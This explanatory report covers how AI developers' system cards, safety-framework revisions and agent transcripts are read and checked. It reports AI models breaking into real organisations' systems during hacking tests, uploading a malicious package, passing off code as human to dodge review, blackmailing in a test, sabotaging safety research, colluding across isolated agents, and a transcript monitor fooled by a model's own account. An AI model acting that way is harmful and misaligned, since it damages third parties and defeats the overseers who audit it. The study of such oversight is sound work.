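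AI-drafted replies to patients raise a different problem, because the doctor has to read each draft before sending it. Suppose a patient asks whether to keep taking a tablet, and the doctor could type a 20-word answer in half a minute. Reading a polite 120-word draft would also take half a minute, and correcting it would take longer. The draft saves time only when the doctor would have written a long reply anyway. The patient may prefer the fuller answer, but has more to read and can't tell from its length or warmth how much thought the doctor gave it.

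The main risk with police reports is losing an independent account. An officer who writes from memory produces one version of an arrest, and the body camera provides another. If the two differ, a defence lawyer or supervisor has a reason to ask questions. If software drafts the report from the camera's audio, the two agree from the start, except where the software misheard words. The officer may then approve a draft that is more complete than their memory. Officers could keep both accounts by recording their reasons for using force or making an arrest before they see the draft.

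## Are AI developers' safety documents growing, and can outsiders check more?

Anthropic's system cards grew about sevenfold between February 2025 and June 2026, but the card for the next version of the same model was a third shorter. OpenAI and Google published much shorter cards in 2025. Outsiders have learned a good deal from the long cards about how models behave in tests, including facts that embarrass the developer. But they can't reproduce many of the results, and when developers describe revisions to their safety promises, they often don't identify what changed.

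### How long the cards have become

Anthropic's system card for its Claude 4 models was 120 pages long, nearly three times the length of the previous card, according to Willison's blog post *System Card* (2025). The card for Claude Mythos Preview had 244 pages, according to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026). For other developers, the best figures come from a mid-2025 comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks.

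| Models covered | Date | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | A little over 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Spring 2025 | 17 |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | Spring 2025 | 31.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | About 120 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | 244 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | 212 |

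The OpenAI and Google figures each cover one card, so they can't show whether those companies' cards have grown. Page counts also exclude companion documents. Google published more results on Gemini in a separate 45-page paper, and Anthropic wrote a 25-page report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

Some developers published far less. The institute found no card for xAI's Grok 3, and the 22-page technical report on DeepSeek's R1 had nothing on safety tests. Readers had too little information about these models, which is a different problem from having too much to read.

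### What filled the added pages

The contents lists in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 give the length of each chapter. In the table, "alignment" means how closely the model behaves as its developer intends, and "model welfare" means whether the model might have experiences or interests that matter.

| Subject | Pages in June 2026 | Pages in September 2026 |
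|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 119 | 49 |
| General capabilities | 56 | 40 |
| Tests for catastrophic risks | 42 | 31 |
| Model welfare | 34 | 27 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 18 | 18 |
| Cybersecurity | 12 | 14 |
| Misuse and hijacking of AI agents | 11 | 13 |
| Summary, contents, introduction and appendix | 27 | 20 |

In the May 2025 card, alignment took up about 30 pages and general capabilities had no chapter. Those two subjects account for almost three-quarters of the growth between then and June 2026.

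Some of the growth is probably needed, because a model that works on its own for hours can go wrong in more ways than a chatbot. The June chapter on alignment covers whether the model can tell a test from real use, and whether it might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Readers would want to know both before relying on the other results.

The capabilities chapter is more useful to customers. Scores for reading charts or running a simulated vending business help them choose a model, but add little to a judgement about catastrophic risk. The last pages of the June card list websites that Anthropic blocked during one benchmark so that the model couldn't look up the answers. Most readers can ignore the list, but someone repeating the test would need it.

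The length of the cards doesn't show that AI wrote them, but AI may have lengthened them by making tests cheaper to run. Anthropic's "automated behavioral audit", in which software probes the model in many invented situations, fills about 20 pages of the June card. Question-by-question results from automated interviews about the model's welfare fill another nine. If Anthropic ran more tests because they had become cheaper, and reported them all, this would be a form of rebound. But Anthropic may have wanted those tests regardless of cost.

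The September card shows that a developer can shorten its safety documents. Most of the cut pages came from the alignment chapter, and some of the general argument may have moved to the separate Risk Report that Anthropic published in August. But a shorter card isn't necessarily easier to check. The June contents list has four headings for tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the September list has none.

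### Who gets through 319 pages

The June card would take more than six and a half hours to read at 300 words a page and 240 words a minute, not counting time to think about it. It was Anthropic's fourth card in nine weeks, after those for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

Even committed readers skip parts of these documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new card at length, wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that at 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure' and skip over various things". *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the review of the September card, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), on the November card, both concentrate on what changed. The November card's account of training had no meaningful differences from earlier versions.

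Reading only what is new is a sensible way to handle repeated text, and most doctors probably treat a colleague's copied notes the same way. But a newcomer, unlike an expert who has read every earlier card, can't tell which parts are new unless the developer marks what has changed.

### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can read the results of hundreds of tests, but they often can't repeat the tests. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a Norwegian research institute's review, which compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Several of the strongest benchmark results depended on Anthropic's own testing software, proprietary methods, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use.

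The researchers found similar practices at the other two companies. They thought Anthropic gave more detail than its rivals on how models compared and on contamination, which occurs when a model sees a test's answers during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination that earlier cards included.

Simula also criticised the June card for reporting bad news quietly, under reassuring headings. The UK AI Security Institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test its behaviour. Simula added that the model was worse at resisting prompt injection (hidden instructions in material it reads) and at handling the risk of self-harm.

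The card's summary partly supports this criticism. It mentions "some regressions" on suicide and self-harm. On prompt injection, it describes the model as broadly comparable to two earlier ones and highlights a record result on one outside benchmark. It doesn't mention the sevenfold increase, and the section on the institute's alignment tests starts on page 129. Seven times a very low rate may still be low, but someone who reads only the summary won't know there was an increase to ask about.

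Independent tests are easier to trust than a developer's own, but they take up little of the cards. The Future of Life Institute counted 5 pages of outside evaluations out of 31.5 in OpenAI's card, and 2 out of 122 in Anthropic's. In Anthropic's June 2026 card, the sections on outside testing filled roughly a dozen pages, or about 4%. In September, Anthropic still ran most of the tests itself.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile a broader measure, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about how they build, test and distribute their main models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

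The two averages aren't directly comparable. For 2025, the researchers rewrote many of the indicators and gathered the information on six companies themselves, whereas in 2024 every company submitted a report. Four of the 13 companies were new to the index, and all four scored in the bottom half, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Two of them, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 46.

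Scores also fell at companies that were in both editions. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The new indicators could explain the small falls more easily than the large ones. The specific facts that companies stopped publishing are better evidence of a decline. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not.

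Wan and colleagues found that companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models and the effects of that use. A longer card doesn't necessarily fill these gaps. Anthropic's June 2026 card is 319 pages long but covers training data and process in less than one page. Companies can disclose this kind of information if they choose to. IBM, which scored 95 in the index, was the only company to give enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data.

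### What long cards have revealed

Developers who write long cards do publish unflattering results. The May 2025 card described a test in which Claude Opus 4 worked for an invented company and learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. As Willison pointed out, the card also showed that Opus 4 was slightly worse than its predecessor at resisting prompt injection when neither had extra safeguards.

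Later cards continued the practice. The June 2026 card gives an example of Mythos 5 trying to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw in an outside tester's closed test environment and read files outside it. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

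In one case, a disclosure may have led to a change within days. The June card originally described a safeguard that made Fable 5 less effective at helping people build rival AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) drew attention to it on 10 June in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, crediting another reader with spotting it. According to the card's changelog, Anthropic had changed the safeguard by 11 June. Fable now passes such requests to an older model, and Anthropic's own apps notify the user.

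The changelog gives no reason for Anthropic's change, so the timing only suggests a connection. Still, a reader found a problem in a 319-page document, and the company changed its practice. A shorter card might have left the safeguard out, but users would have learned of it sooner if Anthropic had told them in the product.

Outsiders can also use a card to dispute a developer's conclusions. In June, Anthropic judged that its model did not pose a particular risk from automated research, partly because AI had not doubled the pace of Anthropic's AI progress for a sustained period. In November, Mowshowitz disputed the same judgement about Mythos 5.2. Days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly up to 3.

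That argument was possible because Anthropic had published a number that would count against its conclusion, which it had not done for some other tests. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to develop new biological weapons, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Without that score, a reader can see results rise from one card to the next but can't tell which result should stop a release.

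### Promises that change between versions

Developers revise the promises about severe risks in their safety frameworks, and someone who reads only the latest version can't tell whether a promise has been removed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often developers' own accounts identify such changes.

Zhu collected the published frameworks of 12 developers and traced 710 commitments through 12 revisions by seven of the developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose or what would follow from a result. For example, changing "must" to "may" would count.

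Zhu then compared each material change with whatever the developer had published to explain the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post. A change was "announced" if a reader of that account would learn what had changed and in which direction. It was "partially announced" if the account mentioned the general subject but not the direction or substance, and "silent" if the account didn't mention it at all. This gives two rates:

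strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Suppose a developer makes ten material changes. Its blog post describes four clearly, covers three only with the phrase "testing procedures have changed", and omits three. The strict rate, which counts the three vaguely covered changes as omitted, is 60%, and the lenient rate is 30%.

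The real figures were similar. Eight of the revisions came with some account of what had changed. Together they contained 392 material changes, of which developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes was 64% under the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, and 30% under the lenient measure, which does not.

| Revision | Form of the account | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
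|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List of changes | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List of changes | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List of changes | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List of changes | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | List of changes | 21 | 86% | 62% |
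| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its capability thresholds, which makes it harder for anyone to show that a model has crossed it. The threshold originally applied to a model that could speed up AI research substantially compared with 2020–2024, "e.g. 2x". The new version refers only to "historical rates", although the company's announcement said that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

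The totals leave out four revisions by xAI, which published no account of any of them. If their 88 material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would be about 71% and the lenient rate 43%. The totals also leave out five Anthropic revisions that score zero by definition because each came with a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked.

### Does a longer account help?

Longer accounts didn't identify much more. Across the eight revisions, the strict rate had a correlation of −0.24 with an account's length in words and a stronger one, −0.58, with the number of separate items the developer listed. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes, while OpenAI listed 12 for 42 and had a much lower strict rate. With only eight revisions, either correlation could be due to chance.

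Turning the account into a list was not enough on its own. The strict rate was 61% for lists and 70% for prose, and this difference is also too small to distinguish from chance. A list item such as "made safeguard requirements less prescriptive" can cover a dozen separate commitments, and a reader still has to compare the two versions of the document to find them.

A redline solves that problem. Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, while the accompanying changelog and version history missed two under the strict standard. But a redline marks a moved comma in the same way as a deleted promise, which leaves readers with the smaller problem of sorting the changes. Anthropic also didn't publish a redline for its largest revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0.

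Developers were more open about strengthening their commitments than about weakening them. Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Under the strict standard, developers failed to identify 70% of these weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers this a sign of decoupling but doesn't claim that anyone hid the changes on purpose. Announcement writers may simply prefer to describe what they have added.

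### How far to trust the coding

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, first sorted all 710 commitments using Zhu's written rules. Zhu then checked 244 individually and accepted the rest after a spot-check of 45 turned up one error. Claude repeated the sorting three times, and Zhu re-examined all 249 cases where any run disagreed. New copies of Claude then sorted those cases again without seeing the earlier answers, and Zhu settled the remaining disagreements.

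Only Zhu and the AI models coded the changes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material. They agreed less well on how to classify the announcements, scoring about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced, which affects the strict rate. On the sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. The lenient rate depends on whether a change was partially announced or silent, and the models agreed with Zhu on that 94% of the time. However, the re-examination and second coding had moved 84 changes from silent to partially announced, enough by itself to lower the lenient rate by about 21 points.

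The results also depend on what counts as one change. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but with both methods a large share of the changes was hard to identify from the developer's account.

Claude judged Anthropic's documents, which contain 165 of the 392 changes, so it may have favoured its own developer. Anthropic's combined strict rate was 62%, close to the average, so there is no clear sign of favouritism. A few independent human coders would provide a better check, and Zhu has published the materials they would need.

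### What developers must file

Two jurisdictions regulate how developers revise their frameworks. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework. If they materially modify it, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess their framework at least once a year, keep a changelog of how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

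Zhu argues that both rules require the wrong thing. A developer can justify a revision in general terms, or describe the changes theme by theme, without listing the commitments it weakened. The strict rate was 60% for the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but there is no sign that it made changes easier to identify. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthened or weakened the commitment.

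New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California already requires incident reports within 15 days. Illinois's law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

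None of these deadlines ensures that an official reads the documents. Suppose a regulator allows one specialist two weeks to check a system card properly. Anthropic published four cards in nine weeks between April and June 2026, which would have taken that person eight weeks to check. If a dozen developers published at that pace, the regulator would need about 11 such specialists. That is a small team compared with what banks' suspicion reports require, but the regulator would have to compete with the developers to hire people who understand the tests.

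Even with enough readers, a regulator could not check the results from the card alone. A specialist with two weeks to read it could find an inconsistency or a weak argument, but could not confirm a score that depends on Anthropic's private software. The regulator would need access to the model and the tests to do that.

Auditors will face a related problem with safety frameworks. If they compare a company's conduct only with the current version, they will treat any unannounced weakening as normal. They need the earlier versions to notice such changes. Anthropic publishes an itemised changelog for the separate framework it uses to comply with the California and EU rules, but it has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders can't check the changelog against them.

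## Do the logs of AI agents get read, and can AI read them?

People read few of the logs that AI agents produce. AI can read far more of them, though it also makes mistakes. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. The company had held transcripts of the break-ins for months. AI then helped it search hundreds of millions of transcripts, but the first search missed an incident, and one automated monitor would have missed the worst incident.

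### How the break-ins came to light

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of data, the "flag". An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and neither company knew. In seven runs, models looking for the flag got into the systems of real organisations.

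Four of those runs were a single incident in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database.

The timeline below draws on two Anthropic publications from 2026, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

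| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems during a test |
| April | The earliest of the other three incidents takes place |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its own transcripts and stops all its cybersecurity tests |
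| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents, in six runs |
| 27 July | Anthropic contacts Irregular and the affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| August | Anthropic discovers transcripts that its search had missed, including the January incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports on all four incidents and on a much wider search |

By 30 July Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the activity. Without the transcripts, the break-ins might never have been discovered.

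But the transcript of the January incident had existed for about seven months, and the earliest of the other transcripts for about three. Anthropic started looking only because another company had found a similar problem. It identified three incidents within a day, so the time needed to search transcripts doesn't explain the delay. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company's monitoring had largely not covered evaluations, particularly those run by outside companies. Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

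Reading the transcripts sooner might have prevented later incidents, but not the harm from the runs themselves. The repository's security software automatically removed the malicious package after about an hour, long before anyone at Anthropic opened the transcript.

A person or program following the run live would have had a better chance to step in, and might have had hours to do so. Each of the seven runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and early in its run Mythos 5 noted in its stated reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay".

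Anthropic regularly runs these exercises before it releases a model, so the transcript of Mythos 5's worst known behaviour probably already existed, unread, when the model's 319-page system card came out in June.

### How long people would need

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, including logs from training and from many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that had signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then read those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

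The table shows how long people would need to do the same work if they spent two minutes on each transcript and worked 2,000 hours a year.

| Transcripts | Number | Hours of reading | Working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| July review | 141,006 | 4,700 | 2.4 |
| Second stage of the wider search | 9.2 million | 307,000 | 153 |
| The whole wider search | 481 million | 16 million | 8,000 |

Even twenty full-time readers would need almost eight years for the second stage alone, so they would fall far short of Naito's condition for real review.

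Two minutes is also too little time to understand a run. Someone reading 240 words a minute would get through 480 words, and a model that works for ten hours writes far more.

Only seven of the 9.2 million transcripts recorded one of these break-ins, or about one in 1.3 million. Someone who did nothing but read transcripts for 40 years would come across about two, and few people could stay alert enough to notice them.

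Reading a random sample would not have solved the problem either, because sampling works well for measuring common problems but poorly for finding rare ones. Six of the 141,006 runs in the July review involved a break-in. If Anthropic had read 1% of the runs, it would have had about a 6% chance of opening at least one of those six. Reading 10% would have raised that chance to 47%, but the chance of finding all three incidents would still have been only about one in 300.

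Anthropic needed the transcripts to learn what had happened, but it had kept them for months without finding out. Keeping a log, however complete, is therefore not oversight. AI made it possible to review transcripts on this scale, because no team of people could have read them in time for the review to be useful.

### What a search can miss

In its July review, Anthropic used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts, partly because there were so many and partly because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, the independent evaluator.

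The AI readers missed the January transcript because it was not among the files they were given. Better reading would not solve this problem, but a complete list of which tests ran and where their logs are would help.

The wider search makes it less likely that other serious break-ins remain hidden, but how much less depends on how often the search overlooks one. Finding the four known incidents again is only weak evidence that it overlooks few. A search that overlooks 30% of such incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the search, which made them easier to find than an unfamiliar kind of incident. The company could measure how often the search overlooks break-ins by hiding invented ones among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

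The first stage looked for signs of internet access. That makes sense after a model has broken into somebody's systems, but it would be less useful for finding a model that did sloppy or dishonest work inside a closed test environment.

False alarms matter too, because somebody has to check them. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the transcripts it read, people would have had 9,200 to examine. At half an hour each, that would take 4,600 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Too many weak alarms also make the serious ones harder to find, as with banks' reports of suspicious payments.

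### When the reader accepts the model's account

In July Anthropic relied heavily on what the models had written about their own actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise.

In September Anthropic took that back, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude "said it believed". The company had studied the same transcripts of the three July incidents more closely and run experiments on them. It concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on.

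In the experiments, researchers restarted a model from the middle of its transcript, sometimes after changing the evidence in front of it. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

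One of the more hopeful findings from July also weakened. An internal research model had stopped its attack after realising that its target was real, which Anthropic took as a tentative sign that newer models respond better. But when researchers restarted the model from earlier points in the run, it usually continued the attack. Its decision to stop may have been luck, and a transcript of one run can't show how often a model would make the same decision again.

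Automated readers can make the mistake that Anthropic made in July. The company tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reviews transcripts after a run caught two of the incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing real was at stake.

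Those results probably overstate how well the monitors that passed would perform in general, since Anthropic tested them on incidents it already understood. The failure is more informative because it shows that a long, confident explanation can mislead an AI reader, much as the Nimrod safety case reassured people who did not look closely at the hazards.

Another Anthropic experiment suggests a partial remedy. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the individual results that the model had received from its software tools, without the rest of the transcript. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident. An AI reader may therefore judge better if it sees what happened before it sees the agent's explanation. But it would lose some useful context, since a harmless test and a real attack can look alike to a reader who doesn't know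 the assignment.

People sometimes wrongly dismiss problems that software flags. Anthropic's models learn partly by practising in "training environments", which are large collections of tasks with automatic scoring. Some of these environments are faulty and reward cheating. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find them, and a person then decides what to do about each flag. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

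The volume of work may be part of the reason. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. Even with automated reading, human attention was still the limit. People now had a backlog of flags to review instead of raw material, and the company had to stop adding material before it could catch up.

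### The false police tip

On 18 July, three days before OpenAI's disclosure, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's job was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. In the tip, the model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

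Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The police don't seem to have known why it was marked as spam, or at least did not explain it. They then found the tip in the site's records, so both organisations had held evidence of it since July. Each learned of it only after something prompted a search. A law that requires developers to report incidents can't help while nobody knows an incident has happened.

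Anthropic's September report, which described the search of 481 million transcripts, came out after the tip was sent but before it was discovered. The search may not have included this transcript. If it did, the tip could easily have been missed, because the task was supposed to use the web and one bad form is much harder to spot than a break-in. According to ABC News, Anthropic said its instructions banned logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that compared the model's actions with those instructions might have found nothing wrong, because they didn't cover this danger, much as the factory's extinguisher checks didn't cover electrical fires.

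Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this type of behaviour and others, such as models working around restrictions to reach data that required a fee. The company considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins and describes their impact as minimal. Minor cases are still useful to someone overseeing many agents, because they are likely to be more common than serious ones, and a developer that finds them early may be able to correct the behaviour before it does more harm.

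### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Outsiders who get access to the logs face the same problem of volume. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

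Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. If all three had read transcripts for ten hours a day, they would have had about eight minutes for each one and no time for the messages.

They therefore left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable". They also used roughly $400,000 worth of AI model credits, so this kind of review is expensive even when AI does most of the reading. A developer or regulator might pay that much to understand a major incident, but probably not to check ordinary work.

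Some of the transcripts were also inaccurate in places, so the investigators could not assume that every record matched what an agent had done.

Even so, the investigation gives good evidence about the overall scale of the incident, because a few errors by the AI readers would hardly change a count of 1,200 agents. More detailed questions, such as what a particular agent was trying to achieve, depend much more on careful reading. For those, it would be important to know whether a person had checked the passages that supported the answer.

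### When reading the logs changes the result

The usual result of an AI test is the share of tasks a model solved, which leaves out how it solved them and why it failed at the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for those details in 6,390 transcripts from nine models that had each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. Many transcripts had more than 10,000 words. If that were the average, one person would need over two working years to read them all.

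Newer models solved more of the exercises, and the best solved 55% of them at least once. Staff who read a sample of the failed attempts noticed that some models had stopped trying, and then used software to find out how common this was.

About 30% of one model's transcripts were unusually long, at around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of an apology and a refusal. It often entered the refusal in the answer box, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The low score on those attempts therefore did not measure whether the model could have done the exercises. A reader who saw only the scores might have concluded that the model was less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was.

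Three other models tended to try for a while and then give up, writing long messages asking for help or explaining that the task was impossible. The institute also found that two models had done little extended reasoning before acting, although the testers had set it to "high". In each case, the score could have understated the model's skill.

Much of this work needed no AI. Counting messages and searching for a stock phrase were enough to reveal the refusals, and both take a computer seconds. But staff had to read some transcripts to learn what to count before they could use software to measure how widespread the problem was. A few hours of human reading are more useful this way than when spread thinly over every transcript.

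The institute also had another AI model label messages, such as those in which a model asked the user for more information. It did this for only a subset of the exercises and, for simplicity, assumed that the labels were right. The labels are therefore weaker evidence than the counts. The evidence of refusals didn't depend on the labels, because anyone could search for the exact wording.

The analysis covered models released up to May 2025, and newer ones fail in other ways. In August 2026 the institute reported a more serious finding from its tests of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model acted outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard practice at the time, but it has since changed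 that practice.

A score for hacking skill would not have shown this, since a model can find the flag with or without doing harm along the way. But the problem was so common that someone who read five of the 43 transcripts at random would have had a 71% chance of opening at least one of the nine. In Anthropic's July review, only six of 141,006 runs involved a break-in, so the chance of finding one by reading five transcripts would have been about one in 4,700.

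## What keeps records tied to real oversight?

Removing requirements and automating evidence collection can both save staff time, but there is little evidence on whether overseers then find more problems. Independent auditors who test systems as well as read documents would probably find more, though few AI developers have had such an audit. An organisation can learn whether its own reviews work by planting known problems and counting how many its reviewers catch. Any of these remedies can also turn into paperwork.

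### Deleting what nobody needs

In October 2017 Hawaii Pacific Health, which runs four hospitals, asked all its employees to nominate anything in its electronic health record that was poorly designed, unnecessary or "just plain stupid". *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff* (Ashton, 2018) describes what they found. Nurses caring for teenagers had a row on their form for the umbilical cord, which the software should have hidden once a patient was 30 days old. Nobody had invited nurses to complain, so for years those caring for newborns had clicked three times for every nappy change because the form required them to record what kind of incontinence the patient had.

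Nurses and aides clicked one row in the chart to show that they had made their hourly round of patients. Managers had added the row to check that the rounds took place, but staff clicked by rote and the entries didn't always match the care they gave. Deleting the row saved an estimated 1,700 hours a month, roughly the working time of ten full-time nurses. The estimate assumes 24 seconds per click, so the real saving was smaller if staff had the chart open anyway.

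By the time of the article, nurses and doctors had made 188 requests. The hospitals had completed 87 and judged 26 impossible. They had also switched off 10 of the 12 most frequent alerts for doctors, who were ignoring them. Ashton had not yet seen a measurable improvement in staff engagement, and gives no figures on patient safety or on whether the hourly rounds continued. This is good evidence that a hospital can find and remove useless record-keeping, but it doesn't show that oversight improved.

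Medicare's 2021 billing reform removed a requirement for doctors nationwide but had much less effect. The government had expected it to save 19 seconds of documentation per visit. In *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2023) found that none of the four specialties they studied saved that much within a year, and only 54% to 57% of doctors in each had cut their documentation time at all. Health researcher Nate Apathy, writing for Penn LDI, a health policy institute, suggested that doctors might need longer to change writing habits developed over years. But Bartelt and colleagues found that notes were still getting longer in 2023.

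Hawaii Pacific Health took the row off the screen, so nobody could keep filling it in. Medicare dropped a requirement but left doctors' templates unchanged. Removing a requirement probably works better when someone changes the form as well as the rule, although two such different cases can't prove it.

### When a shorter rulebook asks for the same work

The Joint Commission (2023), which accredits American hospitals, announced that it had "eliminated and consolidated" more than 200 standards. MLO's *The Joint Commission Retires Select Accreditation Requirements* reports that the commission's earlier review started with requirements that did not support a federal or state rule, were at least three years old, and had led inspectors to mark hospitals down no more than five times in full inspections over several years.

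That last condition is a sensible way to find requirements to delete, because it tests whether a requirement ever uncovers anything. But inspectors may rarely find a fault because every hospital follows the rule, and some hospitals might stop following it once it is removed. The commission could learn more by first dropping a requirement at some hospitals and comparing their conduct with that of the rest.

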